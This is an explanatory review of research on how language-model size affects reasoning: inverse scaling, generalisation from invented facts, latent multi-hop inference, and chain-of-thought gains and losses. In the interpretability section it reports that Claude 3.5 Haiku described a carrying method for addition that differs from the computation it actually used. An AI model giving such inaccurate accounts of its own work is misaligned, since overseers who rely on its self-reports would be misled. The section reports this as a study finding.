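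- *An easier task inside the real one.* Asked what a beagle is *not* a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options, a model may recognise that beagles are dogs and miss the "not".
- *Misleading examples.* The prompt shows several bets in which the sensible choice also happened to pay off, then one in which it did not. A model may have learned to judge bets by their outcome.

The organisers counted a model as larger if it used more training compute, whether from parameters or data. Most of the winning tasks showed inverse scaling in most of the model families tested. On the task about quotes, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. Training models to follow instructions did not reliably help. On a task that asks a model to repeat a sentence with its typing errors intact, performance fell more steeply with scale in some families trained this way.

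Some of the small models' high scores are misleading, as they were on the bat-and-ball problems. The correct answer to every item about John's pets and similar arguments is "Yes". Small models scored close to 100% and most larger ones close to zero, though GPT-4 was nearly perfect. The small models may simply have favoured "Yes" and the low-scoring larger ones a different answer, so the drop in scores is poor evidence that small models reasoned and larger ones did not.

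In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Jason Wei, Kim and colleagues ran the same 11 tasks on PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the original contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four, including the redefinition task. The researchers suggest that medium-sized models can do the easier, wrong task but only larger ones learn to ignore it, though they did not test this explanation directly. Despite the upturn, the largest model was still no better than the smallest on many of the tasks.

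Changing the prompt helped more consistently. When the researchers put one solved example before each question, three of the four remaining curves turned upward at the largest size, and the fourth, for the redefinition task, became flat. This fits the sketch above, in which a rule needs enough evidence to override a habit. Adding written reasoning to the example helped further. Models of every size then got nearly all the arguments about pets right, and performance on the question with "not" rose with size. On the redefinition task, only the largest model improved, by about 6 points, and the curve rose mainly because the smaller models did worse than before. On the quotes, written reasoning helped the models with 8 billion parameters or more, but the largest did slightly worse than the second largest.

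Some of these tasks remained hard for years, but *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that reasoning models mostly held steady or improved on them as they thought for longer. Longer thinking lowers accuracy on some other tasks, but thinking time is a different kind of scale from model size.

### Facts about invented creatures

All these tests compare models that had already finished training, so nobody knows exactly how often each model had seen the habit in question. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, controlled this by inventing the facts. They studied what psychologists call property induction, a kind of generalisation that requires knowing more than a single separate fact. For example, someone who learns that robins have a certain kind of bone will expect sparrows to have it too, but will be less sure about whales.

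The researchers arranged eight invented entities in a tree that splits in two at each of three levels. Siblings, the closest pairs, share six properties, entities one level further apart share four, and all others share two. The names and properties are nonsense words, as in "bisder chubbles bragely", so no model could know anything about them beforehand. The training text never names the categories and only states which entity has which property, using 30 sentence templates such as "Research confirms that…".

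One entity also received an extra property, called the probe, which the text never mentioned for its sibling, the target of the test. Each of the six entities outside this pair received its own extra property, called a control. A model that has learned the tree should assign a higher probability to the target having the probe than to it having a control property from a distant entity, while a model that has only stored the sentences has no basis for favouring either.

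Sobotka and colleagues resumed the pre-training of two families of open models, Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 and 7 billion), from an intermediate stage. For 5,000 steps, every batch of 32 text sequences contained 28 ordinary ones and 4 with facts about the invented entities. The facts made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens.

The main measure is the induction advantage. Let E be the target, f(E) the beginning of a sentence about it, P the probe and C₁ to C₆ the controls. Then

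induction advantage = average over all f of [ log p(P | f(E)) − ⅙ · Σᵢ log p(Cᵢ | f(E)) ]

The researchers averaged over 12 sentence templates, 10 of which were not in the training text. As a small example, take one template and only two controls. If the model gives the probe a probability of 0.08 and the controls 0.02 and 0.005, the advantage in natural logarithms is

ln 0.08 − ½ · (ln 0.02 + ln 0.005) = ln 0.08 − ln 0.01 = ln 8 ≈ 2.1

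The probe is eight times as likely as a typical control. If all three probabilities were 0.01, the advantage would be zero, however well the model remembered the facts it had read. The researchers measured memorisation separately, as the probability of the probe for the entity that had it in the training text.

The models generalised along the tree. In both the 160-million-parameter Pythia and the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the memorised fact became the most likely, followed by the probe for the target and then the controls. When the researchers removed the shared properties and kept everything else, the gap between the probe and the controls disappeared, which showed that the tree had caused the gap. They could also reconstruct the whole tree from OLMo 2's internal representations of the eight names.

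With the same invented facts and the same number of steps, the induction advantage shrank as models grew, most clearly between the smallest and the largest. Among the Pythia models, it was strongest in the 70-million-parameter one, and it was stronger in the smaller of the two OLMo 2 models. Larger Pythia models also memorised the facts faster. By contrast, when the researchers kept the size fixed and started from later stages of the original training, the advantage mostly increased. A comparison of two commercial models would mix the effects of size and pre-training.

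### Why did the larger models generalise less?

The researchers' hypothesis is close to the storage argument that Barron and White tested on very small networks, but it depends on speed. They suggest that a large model stores each fact so quickly that it is under little pressure to find the categories.

To check the hypothesis, Sobotka and colleagues looked at the first 1,000 steps. From early on, the larger Pythia models were ahead on memorisation and behind on the induction advantage. The hypothesis predicts this, but the result does not show that faster memorisation caused the weaker generalisation, because something else that changes with size could have caused both. Each model also kept the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, from its own original training. A better test would slow memorisation in a large model and see whether its generalisation improved.

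The result has other limits. Real sets of categories have exceptions and contain far more than eight entities. The invented facts also appeared in every batch, far more often than a rare fact would in ordinary text, because models in preliminary runs failed to memorise them when they appeared less often. Developers normally give larger models more data. Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may need proportionally more exposure before they form categories, so the curve might rise again with a larger data budget. None of their models is close in size to a current commercial one.

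Both memorisation and generalisation faded within a few hundred training steps of the last invented fact. Models that had learned one tree were worse at learning a second that regrouped the same names. The researchers also taught two 1-billion-parameter models one grouping, then gave them prompts with examples that implied another. After enough examples, the models generalised by the new grouping. The researchers had to use the 1-billion Pythia for this because the 160-million version could not copy a property from the prompt at all, even though small models had generalised better from facts in their training.

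### The smallest model that can draw an inference

Wang and colleagues also trained models on isolated facts, but asked how large a model has to be before it can combine them. A model trained on the facts that A is B's father and B is C's father should be able to infer that A is C's grandfather without writing out any steps. They took 310,116 facts about 14,505 real entities from the database Freebase, and built artificial collections of facts with known rules. They trained models of many sizes from scratch and tested them on facts missing from the training text, with ten options for each.

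Larger models always fitted the training facts better. On the missing facts, however, the loss after long training first fell and then rose as model size increased. The first version of *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Reasoning?* (April 2025) concluded that "overparameterization might hurt reasoning capability". The 2026 version is more cautious. It evaluates each model at its best point in training, where the larger models' disadvantage disappears because it was a result of overtraining.

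The size a model needs depends on the facts. Wang and colleagues measure their complexity with what they call graph search entropy. They treat the facts as a network with entities as the points and relations as the links between them, and calculate how uncertain a random walk through it would be:

H(G) = Nₑ · (log λ + Hʳ)

Nₑ is the number of entities, log λ is the uncertainty about which entity comes next at each step, and Hʳ is the uncertainty about which relation leads there. In the artificial collections, the smallest sufficient model grew by about 124 parameters for every extra bit of H(G). The same linear relationship also predicted the right size for the Freebase facts.

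That is about 0.008 bits per parameter. Earlier work on memorisation found that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, 250 times as much. The ratio is rough because the two studies define information differently, but it suggests that drawing inferences takes far more capacity than storing facts. If so, more complicated knowledge requires a larger model, and a model can have enough capacity to store the facts but not enough to reason with them.

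Overtraining probably does not fully explain why the larger models in *Latent Taxonomies* generalised less, since they were already behind in the first 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues let each model reach its best result, while Sobotka and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of steps. This difference makes their results compatible, since a large model may generalise less at a given point in training and still catch up with enough suitable data.

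### Noticing that a rule has changed

In the experiments so far, a model either received the new rule in the prompt or learned it in training. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) had models discover the new rule from a mistake. A model sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "teq", and answers "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5, and a wrong one earns nothing. At some point, all the correct answers reverse without warning.

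Suppose the right answers were "left" for "baf" and "right" for "teq". After the switch, the model says "left" for "baf" and earns nothing. If it has learned each word separately, it will still say "right" for "teq" and be wrong again. If it infers that the whole rule has reversed, it will say "left" for "teq", although it has not yet seen that word under the new rule. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance on the first new word after such an error.

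Among open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the share of sessions that showed inference rose with the log of the parameter count (correlation 0.827). Commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed inference more often than the open models, and people showed it more often than both. In the sessions that showed inference, people answered over 90% of the first new words correctly and the open models about 80%. Both percentages are inflated because this group included only sessions with good answers.

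This comes closer to correction than the flipped labels do, because the model has to use its failure on one word to revise its answers for the others. But it does not have to find the error, since the missing reward shows that its answer was wrong. With only two possible answers, this also reveals the right one for that word. Besides size, training can also help. When Zeng and Wang trained a model to keep the current rule separate from the individual words in its internal representations, inference became 2.7 times as common.

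The correlation is also compatible with *Latent Taxonomies*. Zeng and Wang tested rules that models inferred from the prompt, and larger models also have an advantage with such rules in the label experiment. Sobotka and colleagues tested what models extracted from new facts in their training. The claim that larger models rely more on memory may be true for a habit or a newly trained fact but false for a rule that a prompt demonstrates clearly.

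### Inverse scaling on ordinary benchmarks

The prize tasks were designed to trap models, so they cannot show how often inverse scaling occurs elsewhere. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked for it in standard benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. They tested 19 open models from four families, with about 1 to 241 billion parameters, on 29,386 questions. They turned off long thinking so that only the models themselves differed.

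For each type of question, they compared every pair of models within a family. They counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and subtracted those that only the larger one got right. On one type of puzzle, which involved fitting pieces of an image together, Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters got 44 questions right that the 32-billion version got wrong, and the reverse happened on 11. The difference is 33 out of 150 questions, or 22 percentage points. A comparison counted as inverse scaling if the smaller model was at least five questions ahead on a type with at least 20 questions.

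There were 375 such cases in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model was ahead in about three quarters of all comparisons. Cases were rare when the models differed greatly in size: the smallest model in a family beat the largest in only 9 of 666 comparisons. In 87% of the combinations of model family and question type where inverse scaling appeared, accuracy rose and fell as size increased, rather than falling steadily. Some of the larger models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes their size hard to compare. Excluding these models left 193 cases.

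Saxena and colleagues then asked both models in each case to reason step by step before answering. The smaller model's median lead dropped from eight questions to zero. The larger model moved ahead in 101 cases, but the smaller one still led by at least five questions in 96. The larger models now correctly answered 43.5% of the questions that they had previously got wrong and the smaller ones had got right. This is the study's best evidence that some of the larger models' errors came from answering too quickly.

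The median overstates the recovery, because in 251 of the 375 cases the smaller model's accuracy fell when it had to write out its steps, which narrowed the gap without any improvement in the larger model. The researchers had also selected cases in which the smaller model was ahead, so part of its lead was probably chance and would have shrunk under any new prompt. The errors that persisted were most common in visual perception, where written reasoning may not help a model that has misread the image. Each comparison was between models from the same family, but these could still differ in training data, post-training and the component that processes images, so Saxena and colleagues do not attribute the errors to parameter count alone.

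## What models can work out without writing any steps

Answering too quickly probably caused some of the larger models' errors in Saxena and colleagues' tests, but a model can answer quickly without recalling the answer from memory. In a forward pass, each layer can use the results of the layer before it, so a model can calculate a correct answer to a problem it has never seen and give it immediately. If models often do this, a lack of written steps is poor evidence of pattern-matching.

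### How many steps fit into one pass

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, networks in which each layer processes every token of the input at the same time. A longer input therefore adds parallel work, but no further steps in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how far written tokens lift this limit. The answer depends on how many tokens a transformer writes first, compared with the length n of the input:

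| Tokens written first | If n = 1,000 | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Parallel work, such as counting |
| About log n | 10 | At most slightly more |
| About n | 1,000 | Simulate any finite-state machine |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Find out whether a chain of one-way links connects two points |
| Up to any fixed power of n | varies | Solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

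A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and reads symbols one at a time, like a turnstile that a coin unlocks and a push locks again. Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The limits rely on standard conjectures in complexity theory. They describe what a transformer can do with the best possible parameters, which training may not find. They also concern inputs of growing length, so a transformer that writes no steps will fail on some long inputs but may get all the short ones right.

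Some tasks need steps in sequence. One is tracking a solid object that can sit in 60 orientations through a long list of turns. Tipping it forwards and then rolling it to the right gives a different result from rolling it first, so counting how often each turn occurs isn't enough. A clock's minute hand also has 60 positions, but if someone moves it forward by a list of amounts, their order makes no difference. A model can add up all the minutes in parallel in a single pass and take the remainder after dividing by 60.

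He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers from scratch on mathematical versions of both tasks. Four-layer networks that wrote no steps solved the clock task with 128 moves, but did no better than guessing after 128 turns of the object. Deeper networks tracked the object for longer, following about 8, 30 and 110 turns with 2, 4 and 8 layers respectively. Networks that wrote down the orientation after every turn solved every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced these written orientations with meaningless filler, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing.

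A task can be possible in a single pass and still be too hard to learn. In a third task of this kind, the order of the moves matters, but a parallel method exists. Networks that wrote no steps did not learn the method and got only a quarter of the answers right.

Ready-made language models had even more trouble with the object. He and colleagues described it in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain of thought, none got more than 3% of the problems right, even with four turns. A two-layer network can follow eight turns, so the models probably failed because of what they had learned, not because of the theoretical limit. With its full chain of thought, the 32-billion-parameter model got 62% of the four-turn problems right.

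A network can also add steps without writing, by running the same layers several times before it answers. *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) describes such a network with only 27 million parameters. After training on about 1,000 examples, it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, while OpenAI's far larger o3-mini scored 34.5%. As He and colleagues point out, the old limit still applies if the number of repetitions is fixed, so the network has to repeat its layers more often as the problem gets longer.

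### Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the forward passes behind individual answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's lighter commercial models. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many do several unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a substitute for them made up of 30 million "features". Few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas.

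For each prompt, the researchers calculated which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer, and mapped the main connections. Since the map describes the substitute, they tested it on Claude by suppressing or adding features and checking whether the answer changed as the map predicted.

Claude correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have stored this answer, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The map contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", and the Dallas features also connected directly to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". A stored answer about Dallas would not have changed this way, so the step through Texas influenced the result.

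The second example is a rhyming couplet. Claude continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green", and Claude ended the line with the added word 70% of the time.

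Claude had therefore prepared an ending without writing it down, though it needed more than one pass to do so. The pass at the line break left candidate endings in the model's internal state, where later passes could use them. The researchers found such plans in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Claude doesn't always plan, or the features they used didn't capture all of the plans.

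To add 36 and 59, Claude used two paths at once. One estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 comes to about 92. The other found only the last digit, using a stored table in which 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

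According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but develops its method of adding separately during training. So if Claude tried to correct itself by going over its explanation of a sum, it would be checking a method it had not used.

Claude has memorized the table, but it also uses it where nobody has asked for a sum. The feature for 6 + 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where Claude had to predict the end of an observation, and in a list of academic references. One reference was to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume came out in 1960. Claude predicted that volume 36 was published in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

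The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only a small part of what happened in the model. The researchers chose their published examples from these successes, so the examples show that Claude sometimes calculates without writing any steps, but not how often it does.

### Recall in two, three and four steps

Many texts mention Dallas and Austin together, which may be why Claude had a direct connection between them. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt used questions for which such a shortcut is unlikely. For example, which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died? Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but hardly any text would mention these facts together.

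Greenblatt designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. He also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which lead almost directly to a name. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first. Its wrong quick answers must therefore have come mainly from the difficulty of combining facts. The scores for immediate answers by three other models were:

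| | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance.

The prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which helped Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Without these filler tokens, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. The numbers contain no information about the question, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. He and colleagues explain that filler allows more computation in parallel without adding sequential steps.

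The Gemini scores are less certain than the others because users cannot switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the beginning of each answer for the model and counted any reply that contained reasoning as wrong. He estimates a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated the results.

Recalling the facts seems harder for models than following the steps. When the prompt included tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the question, Opus 4.5 answered two-step and three-step questions perfectly and got over 75% of the four-step ones right. Research cited by Lindsey and colleagues suggests that a model may have trouble because it finds the first fact too late in its forward pass, after the layers that could have supplied the second.

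Models also did better when they could recall several facts in parallel and add them up. In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. One of his test questions was to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

### Time horizons without a chain of thought

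Comparing quick answers across different kinds of task requires a common measure of difficulty. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the time human experts need to complete a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in expert time, at which it should succeed half the time. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, applied this measure to models that could not write any reasoning before their answers. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that included mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

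For some questions they already had human solving times, and for others they ran small trials. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest from examples. They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, which one can write as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · ln t

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time in minutes, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The 50% horizon is the time at which the right-hand side is zero, so it equals e^(a/b). With the invented values a = ln 3 and b = 1, the horizon is three minutes, and the model would solve 75% of one-minute tasks, 50% of three-minute tasks and 25% of nine-minute tasks. A model with a three-minute horizon can therefore still fail at tasks that a person can do in three minutes or less.

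GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, with a 95% interval from less than one minute to about an hour. Over the whole series, the horizon doubled every 373 days. This trend hardly changed when Ward and colleagues dropped any one model or kept only the questions with measured human times. They also measured each question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve it. On this measure, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubled every 437 days.

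An earlier study found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with written reasoning. At these rates, the horizon would grow about sixteenfold in two years with written reasoning and fourfold without it. Ward and colleagues say that the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most later gains came from written reasoning. However, the 95% interval for their doubling time without written reasoning runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes 182, and the two trends come from different tasks.

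Progress has since been faster than the trend. The researchers had expected, from data up to April 2026, a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gave a best guess of 15 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour.

The range is wide because the tests had become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, and there were too few long tasks to show where it would start to fail. The usual curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail them all, the horizon fell to 19 minutes. When they instead left out the benchmarks on which Astra's scores hardly varied, the horizon was 9 minutes.

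Scores on individual benchmarks do not depend on these assumptions:

| Immediate answers | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28% | 92% |
| Look-ups in a chain | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Astra followed chains of up to ten look-ups without a mistake, but it failed most of the Sudoku and KenKen puzzles, in which every entry restricts the others.

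### Memory or calculation?

Better memory can also lengthen a model's time horizon. Someone who knows by heart that 17 × 17 is 289 can answer at once, while someone else may need half a minute to work it out. If a model has stored the answer, the time horizon still counts it as half a minute of work. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their benchmarks test knowledge of facts, so their measure tracks reasoning imperfectly. Counting o3-mini's tokens doesn't fully solve the problem, because o3-mini may have to derive something that a larger model remembers.

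Greenblatt's questions are better evidence of calculation, since a model is unlikely to have read the answers to such unusual combinations of facts. But the model still has to recall the individual facts, and how readily it can do so matters. On a set of questions that Greenblatt expected to involve better-known facts, Opus 4's two-step score rose from 31% to 52%. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, perhaps because this set left out questions about award winners, which Gemini may know unusually well.

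Claude adds by using stored sums of single digits within a more general method, whereas Barron and White, in their storage argument, treat stored sums and a general rule as alternatives. More stored knowledge could therefore make a model better at working out new answers, as long as it can combine what it has stored. These experiments measured first answers and not corrections, so they don't show whether the model would notice a wrong answer.

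### Does a larger model do more in one pass?

The trend from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 doesn't show how much size matters, because the models also differ in other ways. In Greenblatt's results, the older Opus 4 beat Opus 4.5. A reader of his post noted that Opus 4.5 costs a third as much and suggested that it might be smaller. If so, size may have mattered more than generation, but the size difference is a guess from the price.

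He et al. tested four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They let each model finish its chain of thought, then replaced the chain with filler and made the model answer immediately. The models then got 13% to 33% of the problems right, and the largest did best. Losing the chain lowered each model's score by 52 to 60 percentage points, with no clear trend by size. So the larger models could solve more problems without written steps, but they needed the steps for about as many problems as the smaller models did. The largest model came from a different series, and any of the models might have remembered some answers.

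In *Beyond Chains of Thought* (2025), Hagendorff and Fabi had 18 models indicate their answers by the language they replied in. For instance, one prompt tells the model to answer an unrelated question in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. The model has to solve the problem before writing its first word. The correct language is never English. GPT-4.5 did best on the 4,000 items, with about 75% correct. Smaller models mostly ranked low, with GPT-4o mini at 40% and Claude 3.5 Haiku at 34%.

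These low scores measure more than reasoning. A model that picked one of the two languages at random would score 50%, so models well below that were probably keeping to English out of habit. Hagendorff and Fabi also ran a version in which English was correct, and the models averaged 86.5%, which they take as evidence against shortcuts. The result does show that the models weren't simply switching language whenever a prompt mentioned another one, but it doesn't rule out a habit of answering in English, because a model that always did so would have scored 100%.

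The cleanest comparison by size is between two versions of Llama 3.1, which scored 65.6% with 405 billion parameters and 65.4% with 70 billion. Hagendorff and Fabi still suspect that size helps, if it is measured by how many parameters a model uses per token. Llama 4 Maverick uses only 17 billion of its parameters per token and scored 64.9%, slightly below the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which uses all of them.

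How the parameters are arranged may matter too. Developers can enlarge a model by adding layers or by making each layer wider. Ge and Liao write that adding layers generally helps reasoning more than widening them. This fits the theory, since only extra layers allow more steps in sequence within one pass.

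## Quick and slow answers compared across fifteen models

In 2022, written reasoning seemed to help only very large models. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed models eight solved problems, either with or without the steps to the answer, and then asked a new one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, including the steps lowered the score of the PaLM model with 8 billion parameters from 4.9% to 4.1%. It raised the score from 9.6% to 29.9% at 62 billion parameters, and from 17.9% to 56.9% at 540 billion.

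Wei and colleagues put the threshold for gains from chain-of-thought prompting at roughly 100 billion parameters, though a PaLM model below that size gained 20 points. They found that smaller models wrote "fluent but illogical" chains of thought. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest PaLM converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8.

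Whether larger models still gain more from chain of thought depends partly on what it is compared with. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) retested the claim in eight series of newer models in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. On competition mathematics, it held in seven series when they asked for the final answer alone, but in only four when they began the answer for the model and cut it off after 16 tokens. On a set of logic and language tasks, it held in six series with the first method and all eight with the second.

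The methods give different results because many models reason in writing even when told not to. When instructed not to show any working "under any circumstances", 29 open models still wrote more than 16 tokens a third of the time. If the direct answer already contains reasoning, a chain of thought adds less. Ariel and colleagues ran Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode off. Chain of thought raised its score by 2.7 points compared with requesting a direct answer, and by 16.0 points compared with cutting the answer short.

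### Corrected and spoiled answers

A gain in accuracy also doesn't show how many answers changed from right to wrong. Yang, Gao and Wu (*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, 2026) counted the changes in both directions for 15 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their main test was MMLU, which has 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

Every model answered every question twice. The fast prompt instructed the model to give exactly one letter and no explanation. The slow prompt instructed it to analyse the question, verify its steps and correct any errors in a long "Thought" section, then give a solution. The full wording is in the preprint by Yang, Gao and Wu (2025).

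The gain from the slow prompt again depends on a, the share of quick answers that are right, and on the correction and overthinking rates, c and o:

gain = (1 − a) · c − a · o

For Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the quick answer was right 53.9% of the time, so

0.461 × 0.299 − 0.539 × 0.328 = 0.138 − 0.177 = −0.039

The slow prompt repaired 13.8% of all answers but spoiled 17.7%, a net loss of 3.9 points. For the 32-billion-parameter version,

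0.205 × 0.339 − 0.795 × 0.068 = 0.069 − 0.054 = 0.015

which is a net gain of about 1.5 points. The results for all 15 models were:

| Model and parameters | Quick answers right | Slow answers right | Correction rate | Overthinking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 53.9% | 50.0% | 29.9% | 32.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 60.9% | 63.0% | 35.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 67.8% | 71.8% | 36.5% | 11.4% |
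| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 75.2% | 78.7% | 36.5% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 79.5% | 81.1% | 33.9% | 6.8% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 77.7% | 85.6% | 54.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 35.1% | 35.1% | 29.4% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 52.4% | 55.9% | 35.9% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 60.3% | 65.7% | 40.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 81.1% | 82.4% | 38.1% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 53.5% | 50.9% | 22.5% | 24.4% |
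| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 69.3% | 69.5% | 30.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 72.5% | 73.5% | 34.2% | 11.6% |
| GLM 4, 9 billion | 63.8% | 70.1% | 40.0% | 13.0% |
| Phi 4, 14 billion | 78.1% | 84.1% | 46.7% | 5.4% |

### What improved with size

Most of the improvement in slow answers was also present in quick answers. From the smallest Qwen 2.5 to the largest, accuracy rose by 31.1 points on slow answers and 25.6 points on quick ones. The remaining 5.5 points came almost entirely from a lower overthinking rate. If the largest model had kept the smallest one's overthinking rate, the slow prompt would have changed 26% of all its answers from right to wrong, instead of 5%. Keeping the smallest model's correction rate would have lowered its accuracy on slow answers by less than one point.

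The correction rate was about 30% in the smallest Qwen and Llama models and between 34% and 40% in all the larger ones, but it did not rise steadily with size. It rose more clearly in Gemma 2, from 22.5% to 34.2%. Yang and colleagues conclude that scale makes reasoning much more "prudent" but only modestly more "intelligent". Answer length does not explain the difference in prudence, since the smallest and largest Qwen 2.5 models wrote slow answers of similar length (510 and 523 tokens).

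The averages combine subjects with very different results. Across the 15 models, the slow prompt raised accuracy by 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry, and lowered it by 1.4 in history and 3.0 in political science. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning cannot supply a missing fact, but gives the model more chances to introduce a false one.

When it wrote out its steps, the smallest Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost accuracy overall but gained 22.3 points in mathematics; in political science it lost 12.4. Written steps can therefore greatly help a model far smaller than the size threshold from 2022. That threshold must have depended on how developers trained their models as well as on model size. The gain in mathematics was smaller for the largest Qwen 2.5, at 13.9 points, because its quick answers contained fewer errors to correct.

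### A reasoning model of the same size

QwQ is a reasoning model with the same developer and number of parameters as the largest Qwen 2.5. It corrected 54.6% of its wrong quick answers, compared with 33.9% for Qwen 2.5. The two models made about the same number of quick errors, so this comparison is fairer than one between a small model and a large one.

Yang and colleagues' table contains a mistake for QwQ. It lists both the share of answers repaired and the share spoiled as 10.0%, which would cancel out, yet accuracy rose by 7.9 points. The model's own rates give

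0.223 × 0.546 − 0.777 × 0.055 = 0.122 − 0.043 = 0.079

so QwQ repaired about 12.2% of all answers and spoiled about 4.3%. This matches the reported gain.

The comparison between QwQ and Qwen 2.5 shows that the correction rate can rise a long way without any increase in parameters. It does not isolate the effect of training, because QwQ wrote 1,120 tokens per answer, more than twice as many as Qwen 2.5, and received only the question, without the slow prompt. Phi 4's results also suggest that a higher correction rate does not require more parameters. It has less than half the parameters of the largest Qwen 2.5 and similar quick accuracy, but it corrected 46.7% of its errors.

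### Two separate attempts

The storage argument predicts a flat correction rate. But Yang and colleagues did not ask the models to revise their quick answers. Their equations treat the quick answer as an input to slow thinking, on the theory that a model first retrieves an answer and then adjusts it, but the slow prompt contained only the question. A "correction" here means that a fresh attempt succeeded where a separate quick one had failed, and the model may never have considered the earlier answer.

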